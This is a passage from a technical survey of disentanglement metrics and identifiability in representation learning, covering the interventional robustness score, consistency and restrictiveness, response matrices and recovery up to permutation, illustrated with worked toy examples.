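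Comparing single latents is more instructive. Across the 50 latents, IRS and the mutual information metric were positively related, but some latents scored well on mutual information and poorly on IRS. One of these, from the DIP-VAE, tracked scale. Its average value was almost a linear function of scale, and it ranked in the top 18% on feature importance and the top 33% on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on IRS. When Suter and colleagues held scale fixed and changed the shape's position or orientation, the latent still changed a great deal. Its relation to each of these other factors was noisy, and their effects partly added up, so metrics that measure one factor at a time did not detect them.

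A made-up latent shows how this can happen. Let there be eleven independent factors, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let

z = g₁ + 0.1 × (g₂ + … + g₁₁).

The variance of z is 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1, so g₁ accounts for 91% of it and each of the other factors for less than 1%. By any measure that considers the factors separately, z is a very good latent for g₁. But if all ten small factors switch to 1 together, z moves by 1 while g₁ stays fixed. The largest shift when no factor is held fixed is 2, so the IRS for g₁ is only 1/2.

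*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) introduces the score as a measure of how robustly one factor is disentangled from another. In this example, any single pair of factors would give a score of 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. The larger effect shows up in the disentanglement score only if all the nuisance factors vary together.

### Worst case or average

In ordinary data, the ten small factors all have the same sign in only about one in 500 cases. Whether a score should depend so heavily on such cases is a matter of judgement. Suter and colleagues compare IRS to R², the share of variance that a regression explains, except that IRS measures the worst deviation rather than the typical one. They have critical applications in mind, where a rare failure can matter more than average accuracy.

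The choice can make a large difference. Suppose that glare from a lamp affects 1% of photographs, independently of shape and colour, and that a latent equals the shape (1 for round, 0 for cube) except under glare, when it has the opposite value. The latent matches the shape in 99% of photographs. Under do(round) its mean is 0.99, and setting the glare to "on" moves it to 0, a shift of 0.99; the shift for cubes is the same size. The overall mean is 0.5, so the largest shift with nothing held fixed is 0.5, and the IRS for shape is 1 − 0.99/0.5 = −0.98. Suter and colleagues describe 0 as the value for no robustness, but their formula allows negative scores. The IRS is 0 for both colour and glare, so this nearly perfect shape latent gets a disentanglement score of 0 and is assigned to colour or glare instead of shape.

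If we replaced both maxima with averages weighted by how often each nuisance setting occurs, the same latent would score 0.96 for shape. This seems to describe its behaviour in the workshop more fairly. However, if the workshop moved the camera to a sunny room where half the photographs had glare, the averaged score would drop to 0 even though the encoder had not changed. The worst-case score reveals this weakness before the move. It is less useful when the bad combination will never occur again, or when it occurred only because someone mislabelled a photograph.

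A maximum is also harder to estimate than an average. Suter and colleagues argue that odd photographs should not matter much because the score compares means. That holds when each subgroup contains many photographs, but in a dataset with one photograph per combination, each mean is a single value, and the largest of many noisy values tends to be too large. In another test, Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced eight perfect latents with random noise, and the IRS fell linearly. By the definition, noise unrelated to the factors should average out. But eight factors in ten bins each give 100 million possible combinations, and they had 20,000 samples, so almost no combination had a second sample to average with. The estimated score therefore measures noise in a latent as well as its response to the wrong factors.

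Later comparisons confirm that IRS differs from the other common metrics. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) finds that IRS is not strongly correlated with them and suggests that this may be due to how IRS is computed. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets and ranked them by several metrics. Most of the other metrics had weak or negative correlations with IRS, even when the factors were independent.

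The exception was their own metric, minimality, which is the share of the information in a latent that comes from its best-matching factor. It correlated strongly and positively with IRS on all three datasets and at every level of dependence between the factors. Minimality is an average over the data, not a worst case. So for the encoders that people actually train, the choice between worst case and average may matter less than the glare example suggests, although a ranking of encoders could hide large differences for individual latents.

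IRS is still used. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by four core metrics, of which IRS is the only one based on interventions.

### When factors cause one another

Some researchers reject the score for systems in which one factor affects another. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, tested their method on images of a pendulum, where the pendulum's angle and a light's position determine the length and position of a shadow. They left IRS out of this experiment because, they argue, it would penalise the model for learning the physics correctly. Moving the pendulum must change the shadow, so a correct latent for the shadow must change too.

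Whether this is right depends on what happens to the latent's own factor while the others change. In the workshop with one printer, the software makes round objects red with probability 0.9 and cubes red with probability 0.1. This has the same structure as the pendulum, with shape as the cause and colour as the effect. A perfect colour latent is 1 for red and 0 for blue.

Suppose first that colour can respond to the order. An order to make everything round raises the mean of the latent from 0.5 to 0.9, and an order for cubes lowers it to 0.1. Either shift is 0.4, which is 0.8 of the largest possible shift of 0.5, so a latent with no fault scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If IRS worked like this, Ong and colleagues would be right to exclude it.

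But the definition holds the latent's own factor fixed. If the manager orders every object to be red, the latent is 1. It stays 1 if the manager also orders them all to be round, or all to be cubes, because the order for red overrides the software. Both shifts are therefore zero. The same is true for blue, so the score is 1.

This works for any causal relations among the factors. If z = h(gᵢ) for some function h, then under do(gᵢ = a) we have z = h(a), however the other factors change in response. Setting those factors as well leaves z at h(a), so every disagreement is zero and the IRS is 1 unless h is constant. When Ong and colleagues apply the score to another dataset, they describe it as holding the target factor fixed. Under that description, their objection to using it for the pendulum fails.

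The estimate can be wrong for an imperfect encoder. An example is the earlier encoder, z = shape + 0.5 × colour, in the workshop with one printer. Under do(round), 90% of the objects are red, so the true mean of z is 1.45. A round blue object has z = 1, a shift of 0.45, and cubes give the same figure. The true IRS for shape is therefore 1 − 0.45/0.75 = 0.4. The adjustment still weights red and blue equally, as if shape had no effect on colour, so the estimate is 2/3. The estimate for colour is correct. A perfect latent also gets the correct score, because its value is constant within each group and its mean therefore doesn't depend on the weights.

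Labelled photographs cannot show whether 0.4 or 2/3 is the right score. The workshop with one printer makes 45% round red objects, 5% round blue, 5% cubic red and 45% cubic blue. Two printers, each making its own favourite shape with probability about 0.947 and its own favourite colour with the same probability, would produce the same frequencies without any effect of shape on colour. The weights would then be correct, and the score would be 2/3. The encoder and the photographs are the same in both cases, so one has to know how the factors are related before estimating the score. The score also depends on the workshop as well as the encoder, because the mean under do(round) includes any effect of the order on colour.

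The pendulum dataset also has a more practical problem: it lacks most of the combinations needed to test a shadow latent thoroughly. Such a test holds the shadow fixed while the pendulum and the light move freely, but in the dataset their positions determine the shadow, apart from a little added noise. Ong and colleagues can produce the missing images by intervening on the latents of a trained model, and they call the results "impossible" because the shadow no longer matches the pendulum. Testing the encoder would require such images with correct labels, which could be rendered in a simulator but not photographed.

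They did use IRS on CANDLE, a dataset of realistic rendered images of objects against varied backgrounds. Its factors are confounded but do not cause one another, and their method scored 0.80, the highest of those they compared. Some combinations are missing here too, because large objects do not fit into some of the indoor scenes, and the score cannot reflect how the latents would respond to those combinations.

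## Tests that also check the generator

IRS depends only on the encoder, so a model can get a perfect score even if its generator ignores some of the latents. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit images by changing the latents. Suppose an encoder has one latent for shape and two identical latents for colour, but the generator uses only one of the colour latents. All three latents have an IRS of 1, yet changing the unused one has no effect on the image. According to Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, the main risk of evaluating the encoder alone is that a latent can be correlated with a factor without affecting that factor in newly generated images.

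The generator may also fail on combinations that never occurred in training. If the workshop makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, training never requires the generator to draw a round blue object. Even if the encoder somehow has separate latents for shape and colour, the generator could produce anything when they are set to "round" and "blue".

The easiest check is to change a latent and look at the result. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) encodes two images, replaces one part of the first image's code with the matching part of the second's, and generates a new image. In its examples, the wall colour or the object's shape carries over from the second image and the rest of the first stays the same. To turn this into a score, we need a way to measure the factors in a generated image and a rule about which changes to allow.

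### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. In its example, the factors are an object's size, shape and colour. A latent z₁ is consistent with size if the size never changes while z₁ stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing z₁ alone changes nothing except the size. If both hold, z₁ disentangles size.

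Write D for the generator and r(x) for the true factors of an image x. (Here r is the inverse of the mixing function, so the image has to determine every factor exactly.) To test consistency, draw a value of zᵢ and then draw the other latents twice, independently, from p(z₋ᵢ | zᵢ). Call the two draws z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ. The latent is consistent if

E‖rᵢ(D(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − rᵢ(D(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ))‖² = 0.

For restrictiveness, draw the other latents once, draw zᵢ twice from p(zᵢ | z₋ᵢ), and compare the other factors:

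E‖r₋ᵢ(D(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)) − r₋ᵢ(D(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ))‖² = 0.

Neither property implies the other. Put shape and colour on continuous scales, and let the generator draw an object with

size = z₁,  shape = z₂,  colour = z₁ + z₃.

Fixing z₁ fixes the size, so z₁ is consistent with size. But raising z₁ also changes the colour, so z₁ is not restricted to size. Changing z₃ alone changes only the colour, so z₃ is restricted to colour. But z₃ is not consistent with colour, because the colour also depends on z₁ and can change while z₃ stays fixed.

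Shu and colleagues found both cases when they scored more than 10,000 models from Locatello and colleagues' software library. In one model, a latent determined the object's colour but also changed the type of object. In another, a latent changed only the colour, but the same value gave different colours depending on the other latents.

The encoder versions of the definitions swap the roles of factors and latents. The tester fixes a true factor gᵢ, draws the other factors twice from p(g₋ᵢ | gᵢ), photographs both objects and compares the values of zᵢ. With e for the encoder and f for the mixing function, encoder consistency means that

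E‖eᵢ(f(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ)) − eᵢ(f(gᵢ, g′₋ᵢ))‖² = 0.

For encoder restrictiveness, changing gᵢ alone must leave every latent except zᵢ unchanged.

Encoder consistency is closely related to IRS, and Shu and colleagues turn it into a score in a similar way. They take the mean squared difference in zᵢ between photographs that share gᵢ, divide it by the same quantity for random pairs of photographs, and subtract the result from 1. Like the averaged version of IRS, this score only lightly penalises the shape latent that fails under glare. It needs less information than IRS, because it is enough to know that two photographs show the same colour, for example, without knowing which colour.

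The latent that only separates red objects from the rest has a fault that the generator version detects and IRS misses. If the generator can produce all six colours, some other latent must carry the missing colour information. Fixing the red latent at 0 and resampling the other latents will then turn a blue object green, so the red latent is not consistent with colour in the generator's sense.

### Rules for combining them

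Both properties also apply to groups of latents and factors. Write C(size, shape) if z₁ and z₂ together are consistent with size and shape, and R(size, shape) if changing the two together changes nothing else. Shu and colleagues prove the following rules for any groups A and B:

- C(A) holds exactly when R(all latents outside A) holds.
- If C(A) and C(B) hold, C also holds for their union and for their intersection. The same is true of R.
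- If every single latent is consistent with its own factor, every latent is also restricted to it, and the converse is true too.

The complement rule follows from the definitions because both sides fix the latents in A, redraw the others and compare the factors in A.

The proof of the intersection rule has three steps. Suppose C(size, shape) and C(shape, colour) hold. By the complement rule, R(colour) and R(size) hold, so changing the colour latent changes only the colour, and changing the size latent changes only the size. Changing one and then the other therefore never changes the shape, which gives R(size, colour). Applying the complement rule again gives C(shape).

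The middle step relies on an assumption about the support. To change one latent and then the other, we have to pass through a combination that occurs in the data. Suppose the large objects are all red and the small ones are all blue. The colour latent then determines the size latent, so redrawing size never changes anything and R(size) holds trivially, as does R(colour). But switching from large and red to small and blue could change the shape without violating either condition. Shu and colleagues therefore assume that a path of permitted single steps always exists, and they show by counterexample that the union rule for R can fail without one.

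### What weak supervision guarantees

These definitions made it possible to prove which kinds of partial information are enough for disentanglement. Shu and colleagues consider training that makes the generated data, including the partial information, follow the same distribution as the real data. If the match is exact, they obtain these guarantees for the factor in question, for both the generator and the encoder:

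| Extra information about one factor | Guaranteed property |
|---|---|
| Its value in each image | Consistency |
| Pairs of images that share it | Consistency |
| Pairs of images, with a note of which has more of it | Consistency |
| Pairs of images that differ in nothing else | Restrictiveness |

The proof for pairs that share a factor, such as colour, starts from the fact that the difference between the two colours is zero in every real pair. If the generated pairs have the same distribution, their colour difference must also be zero. The generator makes each pair by keeping the colour latent fixed and drawing the other latents twice, so a zero difference is what consistency requires. Pairs that differ only in colour share all the other factors, so the same proof gives consistency for those factors, and the complement rule then gives restrictiveness for colour.

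None of the first three kinds guarantees restrictiveness. The counterexample, which is similar to the 45-degree rotation, has three factors: an angle g₁ and the two coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a disc. The generator sets g₁ = z₁, but it obtains the point by rotating (z₂, z₃) through the angle z₁. Rotating the disc doesn't change its distribution, so the generated images and their labels for g₁ have the same distribution as the real ones. But changing z₁ also moves the point. Similarly, people who label the content of images and hope that the remaining latents will capture style have no guarantee that changing the content latent will leave the style unchanged.

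To check the theory, Shu and colleagues trained 864 generative adversarial networks on Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes with six factors. In these networks, a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They gave each model information about only one factor or one overlap between groups of factors. The supervised factor generally got the highest score for the predicted property. They also tested the intersection rule in six settings and found the predicted result in five. They traced the failure in the sixth to a hyperparameter that kept the generated distribution from matching the real one.

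Across these 864 models, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other and the training targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the networks' biases but leave the reason open. They think it explains why many researchers believed that labels for a factor, or pairs that share it, are enough to disentangle that factor.

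Models trained on pairs for every factor scored consistently well on established metrics across five datasets, and on some metrics they beat models trained with full labels. Consistency and restrictiveness also correlated with those metrics closely enough to help choose hyperparameters. Locatello and colleagues had found no way to identify a good run without labels for the true factors, but these results suggest that pairs would be enough.

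However, all of these measurements used the encoder versions. The generator versions need the function r, which is unknown for generated images, so Shu and colleagues trained an encoder to invert each finished generator and scored that encoder on real data. Because the encoder was trained only on generated images, its scores should reflect the generator's structure, but they could also reflect the encoder's errors.

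### Is conditional resampling an intervention?

The definitions allow correlated factors because they draw the remaining variables from a conditional distribution, such as p(g₋ᵢ | gᵢ). In the workshop with two printers, a perfect shape latent also carries information about colour, so metrics based on mutual information penalise it. Consistency does not penalise it, because the latent stays the same when only the colour changes. Shu and colleagues say that the interventions of Suter and colleagues inspired their definition, but that they used conditional sampling instead because it is simpler.

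Replacing intervention with conditioning makes little difference to the exact definition. Every comparison is between two complete settings of the factors, and a complete setting determines the photograph regardless of how it was produced. Conditioning changes only how often each comparison occurs. A mean of squared differences is zero only if every difference that can occur is zero, so the frequencies don't matter as long as the same combinations remain possible. In the generator version, the tester also sets the generator's inputs directly, which is an intervention on the model even though the values come from a conditional distribution.

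The frequencies do affect the score. For the latent z = shape + 0.5 × colour, the consistency score would be 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for colour if shape and colour were independent. With the two printers it is 0.92 for shape and 0.69 for colour, because photographs that share a shape usually also share a colour, which hides some of the mixing. If the workshop made only round red objects and cubic blue ones, both scores would be 1. Confounding makes this score too high, whereas conditioning made IRS too low.

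### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, start from Suter and colleagues' model of a disentangled process. They object that IRS does not check whether two correlated factors are encoded in the same latent. They propose two metrics, one for the assignment of latents to factors and one for the generated images. Both allow several latents per factor, since an angle, for example, may need a sine and a cosine.

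Their first metric is unconfoundedness (UC). Let Zᵢ be the set of latents assigned to factor gᵢ. For each pair of factors, the metric divides the number of shared latents by the number of latents in either set, then averages over all pairs:

UC = 1 − average of |Zᵢ ∩ Zⱼ| / |Zᵢ ∪ Zⱼ|.

If one factor has latents 1, 2 and 3 and another has latents 2, 3 and 6, they share two of the four latents, so UC is 0.5. A score of 1 means that no two factors share a latent, and 0 means that all factors have the same set.

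The second metric, counterfactual generativeness (CG), tests whether a factor in the generated image responds only to its own latents. The procedure for a photograph of a red cone is as follows.

1. Generate the image from its unchanged latents, and ask a pretrained classifier for the probability that the object is red.
2. Move the colour latents far from their current values, generate a new image, and record how much the probability changes.
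3. Restore the colour latents, move all the other latents instead, and record the change again.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two changes, and average over photographs and factors.

In a perfect model, changing the colour latents reduces the probability of red to 0 and changing the other latents leaves it unchanged, so CG is 1. If the probability falls by 0.9 in step 2 and by 0.1 in step 3, this photograph contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

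### The CANDLE experiments

Reddy and colleagues also built CANDLE, the dataset on which Ong and colleagues later used IRS. Each of its 12,546 images shows an object in front of a photographic background. The six factors are the scene (16 values), the object's type (5), size (3), colour (5) and rotation (6), and the position of an artificial light (3). These allow 21,600 combinations, so at least 41.9% are missing.

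Some of the gaps come from rules that Reddy and colleagues list and call observed confounding. For example, there are no cones in the hall, and no yellow objects on the bridge because they would blend into its warm colours. The unobserved confounding includes the interaction between the artificial light and the scene's natural light. Distance is another complication, because a large object far away can cover as many pixels as a small one nearby.

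The paper trains several models with 64 latents each. The table shows the results when each factor gets five latents. The last row is the paper's own method, which uses labels for 10% of the images and gives extra weight to reconstructing the area around the object.

| Model | IRS | UC | CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
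| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| FactorVAE with labels and object areas | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The β-VAE has a high IRS but almost no unconfoundedness. Its UC of 0.11 is what we would get if five factors were assigned the same five latents and the sixth shared four of them. The latents may mix all six factors, but both scores are also compatible with a model that learned the scene and little else. The models reconstructed the backgrounds well but often lost the object, so they may have had hardly any latents for its colour or size. A latent that responds only to the scene has a high IRS, and UC assigns five latents to colour even if none of them represents it.

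On dSprites, which has no confounding, the metrics disagreed in the opposite direction. With one latent per factor, the DIP-VAE got a UC of 0.90, an IRS of 0.12 and a CG of 0.04. UC measures whether different factors have different latents, but not whether those latents respond to the right factors.

UC also depends heavily on how many latents the experimenter assigns to each factor. When Reddy and colleagues raised this number from one to two, the DIP-VAE's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 with no change to the model. Even a perfect model with one latent per factor can score lower when two are assigned. If every factor receives the same spare latent as its second, each pair of factors shares one latent out of three, and UC is 0.67. The implementation uses IRS to assign the latents, so errors in IRS carry over to UC, which is supposed to correct IRS.

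CG also has problems. Its classifier has to label images unlike those it was trained on, especially when the procedure moves dozens of latents to extreme values at once. On CANDLE, the classifier may also have learned that an object on the bridge is never yellow, and so use the scene to predict the colour. Reddy and colleagues found that the choice of classifier architecture made no significant difference, but different classifiers trained on the same images could share this error. Because CG takes an absolute value, a model whose colour responds only to the wrong latents would also score 1.

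### High scores with little training

Reddy and colleagues also report that a model can get a good IRS with very little training. They tested this on a separate set of 432 simple images in which all cylinders are red, all cones green and all cubes blue. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), a β-VAE had an IRS of 0.99 but produced poor reconstructions, and its score was the same once the reconstructions had become good. All four models they tried on these images scored 0.99 on IRS, 0 on UC and at most 0.04 on CG.

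I doubt these results tell us much about training. The dataset has the same missing combinations as the workshop that makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, so almost any encoder, trained or not, would score near 1. A fairer test would repeat the experiment on data that contain every combination.

The broader criticism is sound, though, and Suter and colleagues themselves recommended using IRS alongside information-based metrics. The ranking in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* uses both IRS and a measure of informativeness.

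### Response matrices

Leeb and colleagues test the generator without labels or a classifier, by using the model's own encoder to examine the generated images. They draw a set of latents, replace zⱼ with a new random value, generate images from both versions and encode them again. If the encoder returns ẑ for the original and ẑ′ for the changed version, the entry of the latent response matrix for latents j and k is given by

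Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(ẑ′ₖ − ẑₖ)²].

The factor of ½ makes a diagonal entry equal 1 when the encoder perfectly recovers an independent standard Gaussian latent. A diagonal entry near 0 means changing the latent has no effect that the encoder can detect, as with the unused colour latent. Off-diagonal entries show where changing one latent affects another.

A perfect matrix does not prove that the latents match the factors. Suppose the latents are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the factors, and the generator and encoder invert each other exactly. Changing z₁ alters both elongation and hue, but the encoder recovers a change in z₁ alone, so the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Leeb and colleagues therefore have another version that uses labels to choose latent changes corresponding to a single true factor. Their causal disentanglement score measures whether each latent responds to only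 one factor, and by symmetry the rotated latents would get the lowest possible value.

*FlexCausal* (2026) uses the same cycle of decoding and encoding in training. It changes one latent, calculates the effect on the latents that depend on it, and penalises any change in the other latents after re-encoding. The test can therefore handle factors that cause one another, provided the model has the right causal graph.

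*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a response matrix to robot learning. The system is a latent action model, which learns from videos without action labels. An encoder compares two consecutive frames and produces a code for what changed, and a predictor uses the first frame and this code to predict the second frame. Earlier models put camera motion, arm movements and everything else into a single code. GDLAM divides the code into four groups of 32 numbers, one for slowly changing appearance and three for motion. Each group has a gate, which is a map of the image regions the group can affect.

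To test the groups, Yang and colleagues add noise to one group and decode the result. They say they also re-encode it, but their matrix formula uses only the decoded features. The entry for groups i and j is the size of the change that noise in group j causes inside group i's gate, divided by the size of the original features there. On 500 pairs of video clips, the average diagonal entry was 0.91 and the average off-diagonal entry, which they call leakage, was 0.05. When they inserted groups from other clips instead of adding noise, no entry changed by more than 0.03. A network trained to predict each group from the other three explained only 14% of the variance.

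The best of the five earlier models, MVP-LAM, had a diagonal of 0.68 and a leakage of 0.24, and the same kind of prediction explained 47% of the variance. GDLAM's leakage of 0.05 is about a fifth of MVP-LAM's, although Yang and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude lower than any other model's. The comparison also favours GDLAM. The earlier models have no groups, so Yang and colleagues cut each code in half after training and used fixed halves of the image as gates.

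Because of the gates, the matrix mainly tests whether the groups affect different parts of the image. Separate groups for the shape and colour of one object would appear to leak, since both change the same pixels. Low leakage also doesn't show what any group represents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups need not correspond to concepts people would recognise.

They argue that correlational metrics can give a high score to groups that are uncorrelated in the test data but not separate under intervention. In their comparison, however, the response matrix ranked all six models in the same order as the three correlational metrics. Better evidence comes from a version of GDLAM without a designated group for static appearance. Its score on DCI, a metric based on feature importance, fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. But the share of the motion groups' gates that covered the static background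 rose from 0.09 to 0.19, so these groups had begun to pick up appearance as well as motion. That share comes from inspecting the gates, not from an intervention. The ablation results also need some caution, because the DCI after removing the training term that separates static from moving content is 0.64 in the main text and 0.83 in the appendix.

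## Recovery up to permutation and elementwise transformation

Scores such as IRS and consistency measure disentanglement by degree. Theorems require an exact criterion for success, so causal representation learning, the study of when and how one can recover causal variables from raw observations, mostly uses an all-or-nothing definition. Each latent must match one true factor, but the latents can be in any order and on any scale.

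### The definition

Suppose that an image determines its factors exactly and that the encoder adds no noise. The latents are then a function of the factors, namely the mixing function followed by the encoder. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, state the condition on this function as follows. There must be a permutation π and invertible scalar functions h₁, …, hₙ such that

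zᵢ = hᵢ(g_π(i)) for i = 1, …, n.

The permutation assigns a different factor to each latent and leaves none out. Each hᵢ may stretch, shift, flip or bend its factor, as long as the factor can still be recovered from the latent. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines disentanglement by this condition and also requires each hᵢ to be a diffeomorphism, meaning that it and its inverse are both smooth.

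Take elongation (g₁) and hue (g₂) again, both on continuous scales. An encoder with

z₁ = g₂³,  z₂ = 1 − 2g₁

passes, because hue is the cube root of z₁ and elongation is (1 − z₂)/2. (The stricter version rejects it on a technicality, since the cube root has infinite slope at zero.) An encoder with

z₁ = g₁ + g₂,  z₂ = g₁ − g₂

fails. It loses no information, since half the sum of the latents is g₁ and half their difference is g₂. But stretching the object changes both latents, and so does changing its hue.

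The same condition can be checked with the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of zᵢ with respect to gⱼ. When the hᵢ are smooth, recovery means that the Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with its rows reordered, with the same reordering for every setting of the factors. The rows are (0, 3g₂²) and (−2, 0) for the encoder that passes, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the one that fails.

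The pattern must also be the same everywhere. Suppose the data contain only very short and very long objects, and an encoder outputs (elongation, hue) for the long ones and (hue, elongation) for the short ones. Its Jacobian has the right form at every point, but neither latent represents the same factor throughout the data. A smooth invertible map cannot switch factors like this if the possible settings of the factors form one connected region.

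### The entanglement graph

In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) define an entanglement graph, which has an arrow from a factor to a latent unless the latent can be computed without that factor. They prove that, for differentiable functions on all of real space, an arrow is missing exactly when the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is zero everywhere. When the factors are recovered up to permutation and elementwise transformation, exactly one arrow leaves each factor and exactly one reaches each latent. The graph of the sum-and-difference encoder has all four possible arrows.

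Many encoders lie between these extremes. For example, if z₁ = g₁ and z₂ = g₁ + g₂, the graph has three arrows, and z₁ is a clean latent but z₂ is not. Lachapelle and colleagues call a model partially disentangled if its graph is neither a permutation nor complete, and much of their theory predicts which arrows will remain.

They draw the arrows the other way, from learned latents to true factors. The direction makes no difference when recovery is complete, but it can change the graph when recovery is partial. Let z₁ = g₁, z₂ = g₁ + g₂ and z₃ = g₂ + g₃. The graph from factors to latents has five arrows. Solving for the factors gives g₁ = z₁, g₂ = z₂ − z₁ and g₃ = z₃ − z₂ + z₁, so the graph from latents to factors has six.

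### What the definition gives up

Unlabelled images do not determine the order or units of the latents, because a generator can undo any change to either. Baumgartner and colleagues say that exact recovery is generally impossible without supervision because the latents have no defined scale or offset.

This argument alone would also permit rotations of the latents, since a generator can undo those too. But changing only the hue changes both rotated latents, whereas reordering the latents or changing their units never affects how many of them change. Interventions on single factors therefore rule out the rotation, but they cannot determine the order or units unless someone also records which factor changed and by how much.

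The user of a recovered representation therefore has to work out which latent corresponds to which factor, and doesn't know each latent's units, direction or zero point. In z₂ = 1 − 2g₁, a higher value means a less elongated object, and zero corresponds to an elongation of 0.5. A nonlinear transformation also distorts the spacing between values. As g₂ goes from 1 to 2 to 3, its cube goes from 1 to 8 to 27, so equal steps in hue become very unequal steps in the latent.

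The lost spacing matters for the most common causal question, how much a treatment changes an outcome on average. Suppose the outcome is 0 and 3 for two untreated patients and 2 for each of two treated patients. The treated mean is higher, 2 against 1.5. If a latent records the cube of the outcome, the treated mean is 8 and the untreated mean is 13.5, so the treatment appears to lower the outcome when it actually raises it. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that elementwise recovery is not enough to estimate such effects when the treatment or the outcome is itself latent, without further information such as a direct measurement.

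Other uses of a latent don't depend on the factor's original scale. Adjusting for a confounder means comparing cases that share its value, and if the latent is an invertible function of the confounder, cases with the same latent value also have the same confounder value. Mutual information between two factors doesn't depend on their scales either.

Some users need more than invertibility. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a person who turns a knob for each factor, watches the latents and names each one. They require the latent to always rise or always fall as the knob turns, after averaging over any noise, because a latent that shuffled the values of its factor would be hard to name. A continuous invertible function on an interval always rises or always falls, so the requirement adds nothing there. It matters for a discrete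 factor such as object size, where an invertible encoder could number the sizes in the order medium, large, small.

### Stronger and weaker guarantees

Theorems guarantee different degrees of recovery. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) distinguish permutation with rescaling, elementwise recovery and affine recovery. Li and colleagues add recovery in blocks. The examples in the table have three factors.

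| Guarantee | Relation of latents to factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | Each latent is a multiple of one factor | (3g₂, −g₁, 2g₃) |
| Elementwise | Each latent is an invertible function of one factor | (g₂³, 1 − 2g₁, exp g₃) |
| Blocks | Each group of latents is an invertible function of one group of factors | (g₁ + g₂, g₁ − g₂, exp g₃) |
| Affine | z = Ag + b with an invertible matrix A | (g₁ + g₂, g₂ + g₃, g₃ + g₁) |
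| Any invertible map | No information lost | (g₁ + g₂², g₂ + g₃², g₃) |

Permutation with scaling implies both elementwise and affine recovery, but neither of these implies the other, so the rows can't all be ranked by strength. Affine recovery keeps the spacing but may mix all the factors, while elementwise recovery separates the factors but may distort their scales nonlinearly. An encoder that achieves both recovers each factor up to order, scale and a shift. This would be enough to tell whether one treatment has twice the average effect of another on the same factor, but not whether the effect is positive.

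Li and colleagues call block recovery weaker but often more realistic. It is enough for some purposes. For example, Yao and colleagues point out that several confounders can stay mixed in one block, because adjusting for the block adjusts for all of them.

### From perfect robustness to recovery

The definition is closely related to the intervention tests, although it does not involve holding one factor fixed while others change. Suppose every latent has an IRS of 1 for some factor, and every combination of factor values can occur. Let z be a latent and gᵢ its factor, and write z = h(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ).

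An IRS of 1 means that the worst disagreement is zero for every value a of gᵢ. The mean of z under do(gᵢ = a) is some number m(a). Setting the other factors to b as well gives exactly h(a, b), since nothing is left to vary. Zero disagreement therefore means that h(a, b) = m(a) for every b, so z depends on gᵢ alone. (For continuous factors, the average could hide isolated exceptions, which continuity of h rules out.)

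Suppose also that there are as many latents as factors and that the whole map from factors to latents is invertible. If no latent had colour as its factor, two objects that differed only in colour would have the same latents, which contradicts invertibility. So every factor has at least one latent, and since there are equally many of each, it has exactly one. The same argument shows that each latent is an invertible function of its factor. If the colour latent had the same value for red and blue, a red cube and an otherwise identical blue cube would have the same latents. The latents therefore recover the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation. The converse also holds, as we saw for latents of the form z = h(gᵢ).

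A perfect IRS does not guarantee recovery. If z₁ and z₂ both equal the shape and no latent represents colour, each latent still has an IRS of 1, and so does the encoder as a whole. Good reconstruction would rule this out, since a generator cannot draw the right colour from latents that don't contain it. Perfect reconstruction guarantees that the encoder is invertible, so IRS and reconstruction together test for recovery when there are as many latents as factors. With a spare latent, an encoder that outputs (shape, shape, colour) passes both tests. Marconato and colleagues consider such copies harmless because a user can trace each of them to the same factor.

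They prove a version of the first half of this argument that allows for noise by replacing the difference between means with a divergence between whole distributions. This matters for variational autoencoders, where the mean of a latent may depend only on shape while its spread is larger for red objects. The original IRS is then 1, even though the latent carries information about colour. In their version, the worst-case disagreement is zero exactly when each latent depends on only one factor.

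Both halves of the proof depend on the condition that all combinations of factor values occur. They fail for the workshop that makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, because no two of its objects differ in colour alone. The proof also covers only perfect scores, so it does not establish how close to recovery an encoder with an IRS of 0.95 must be.

### Is the definition causal?

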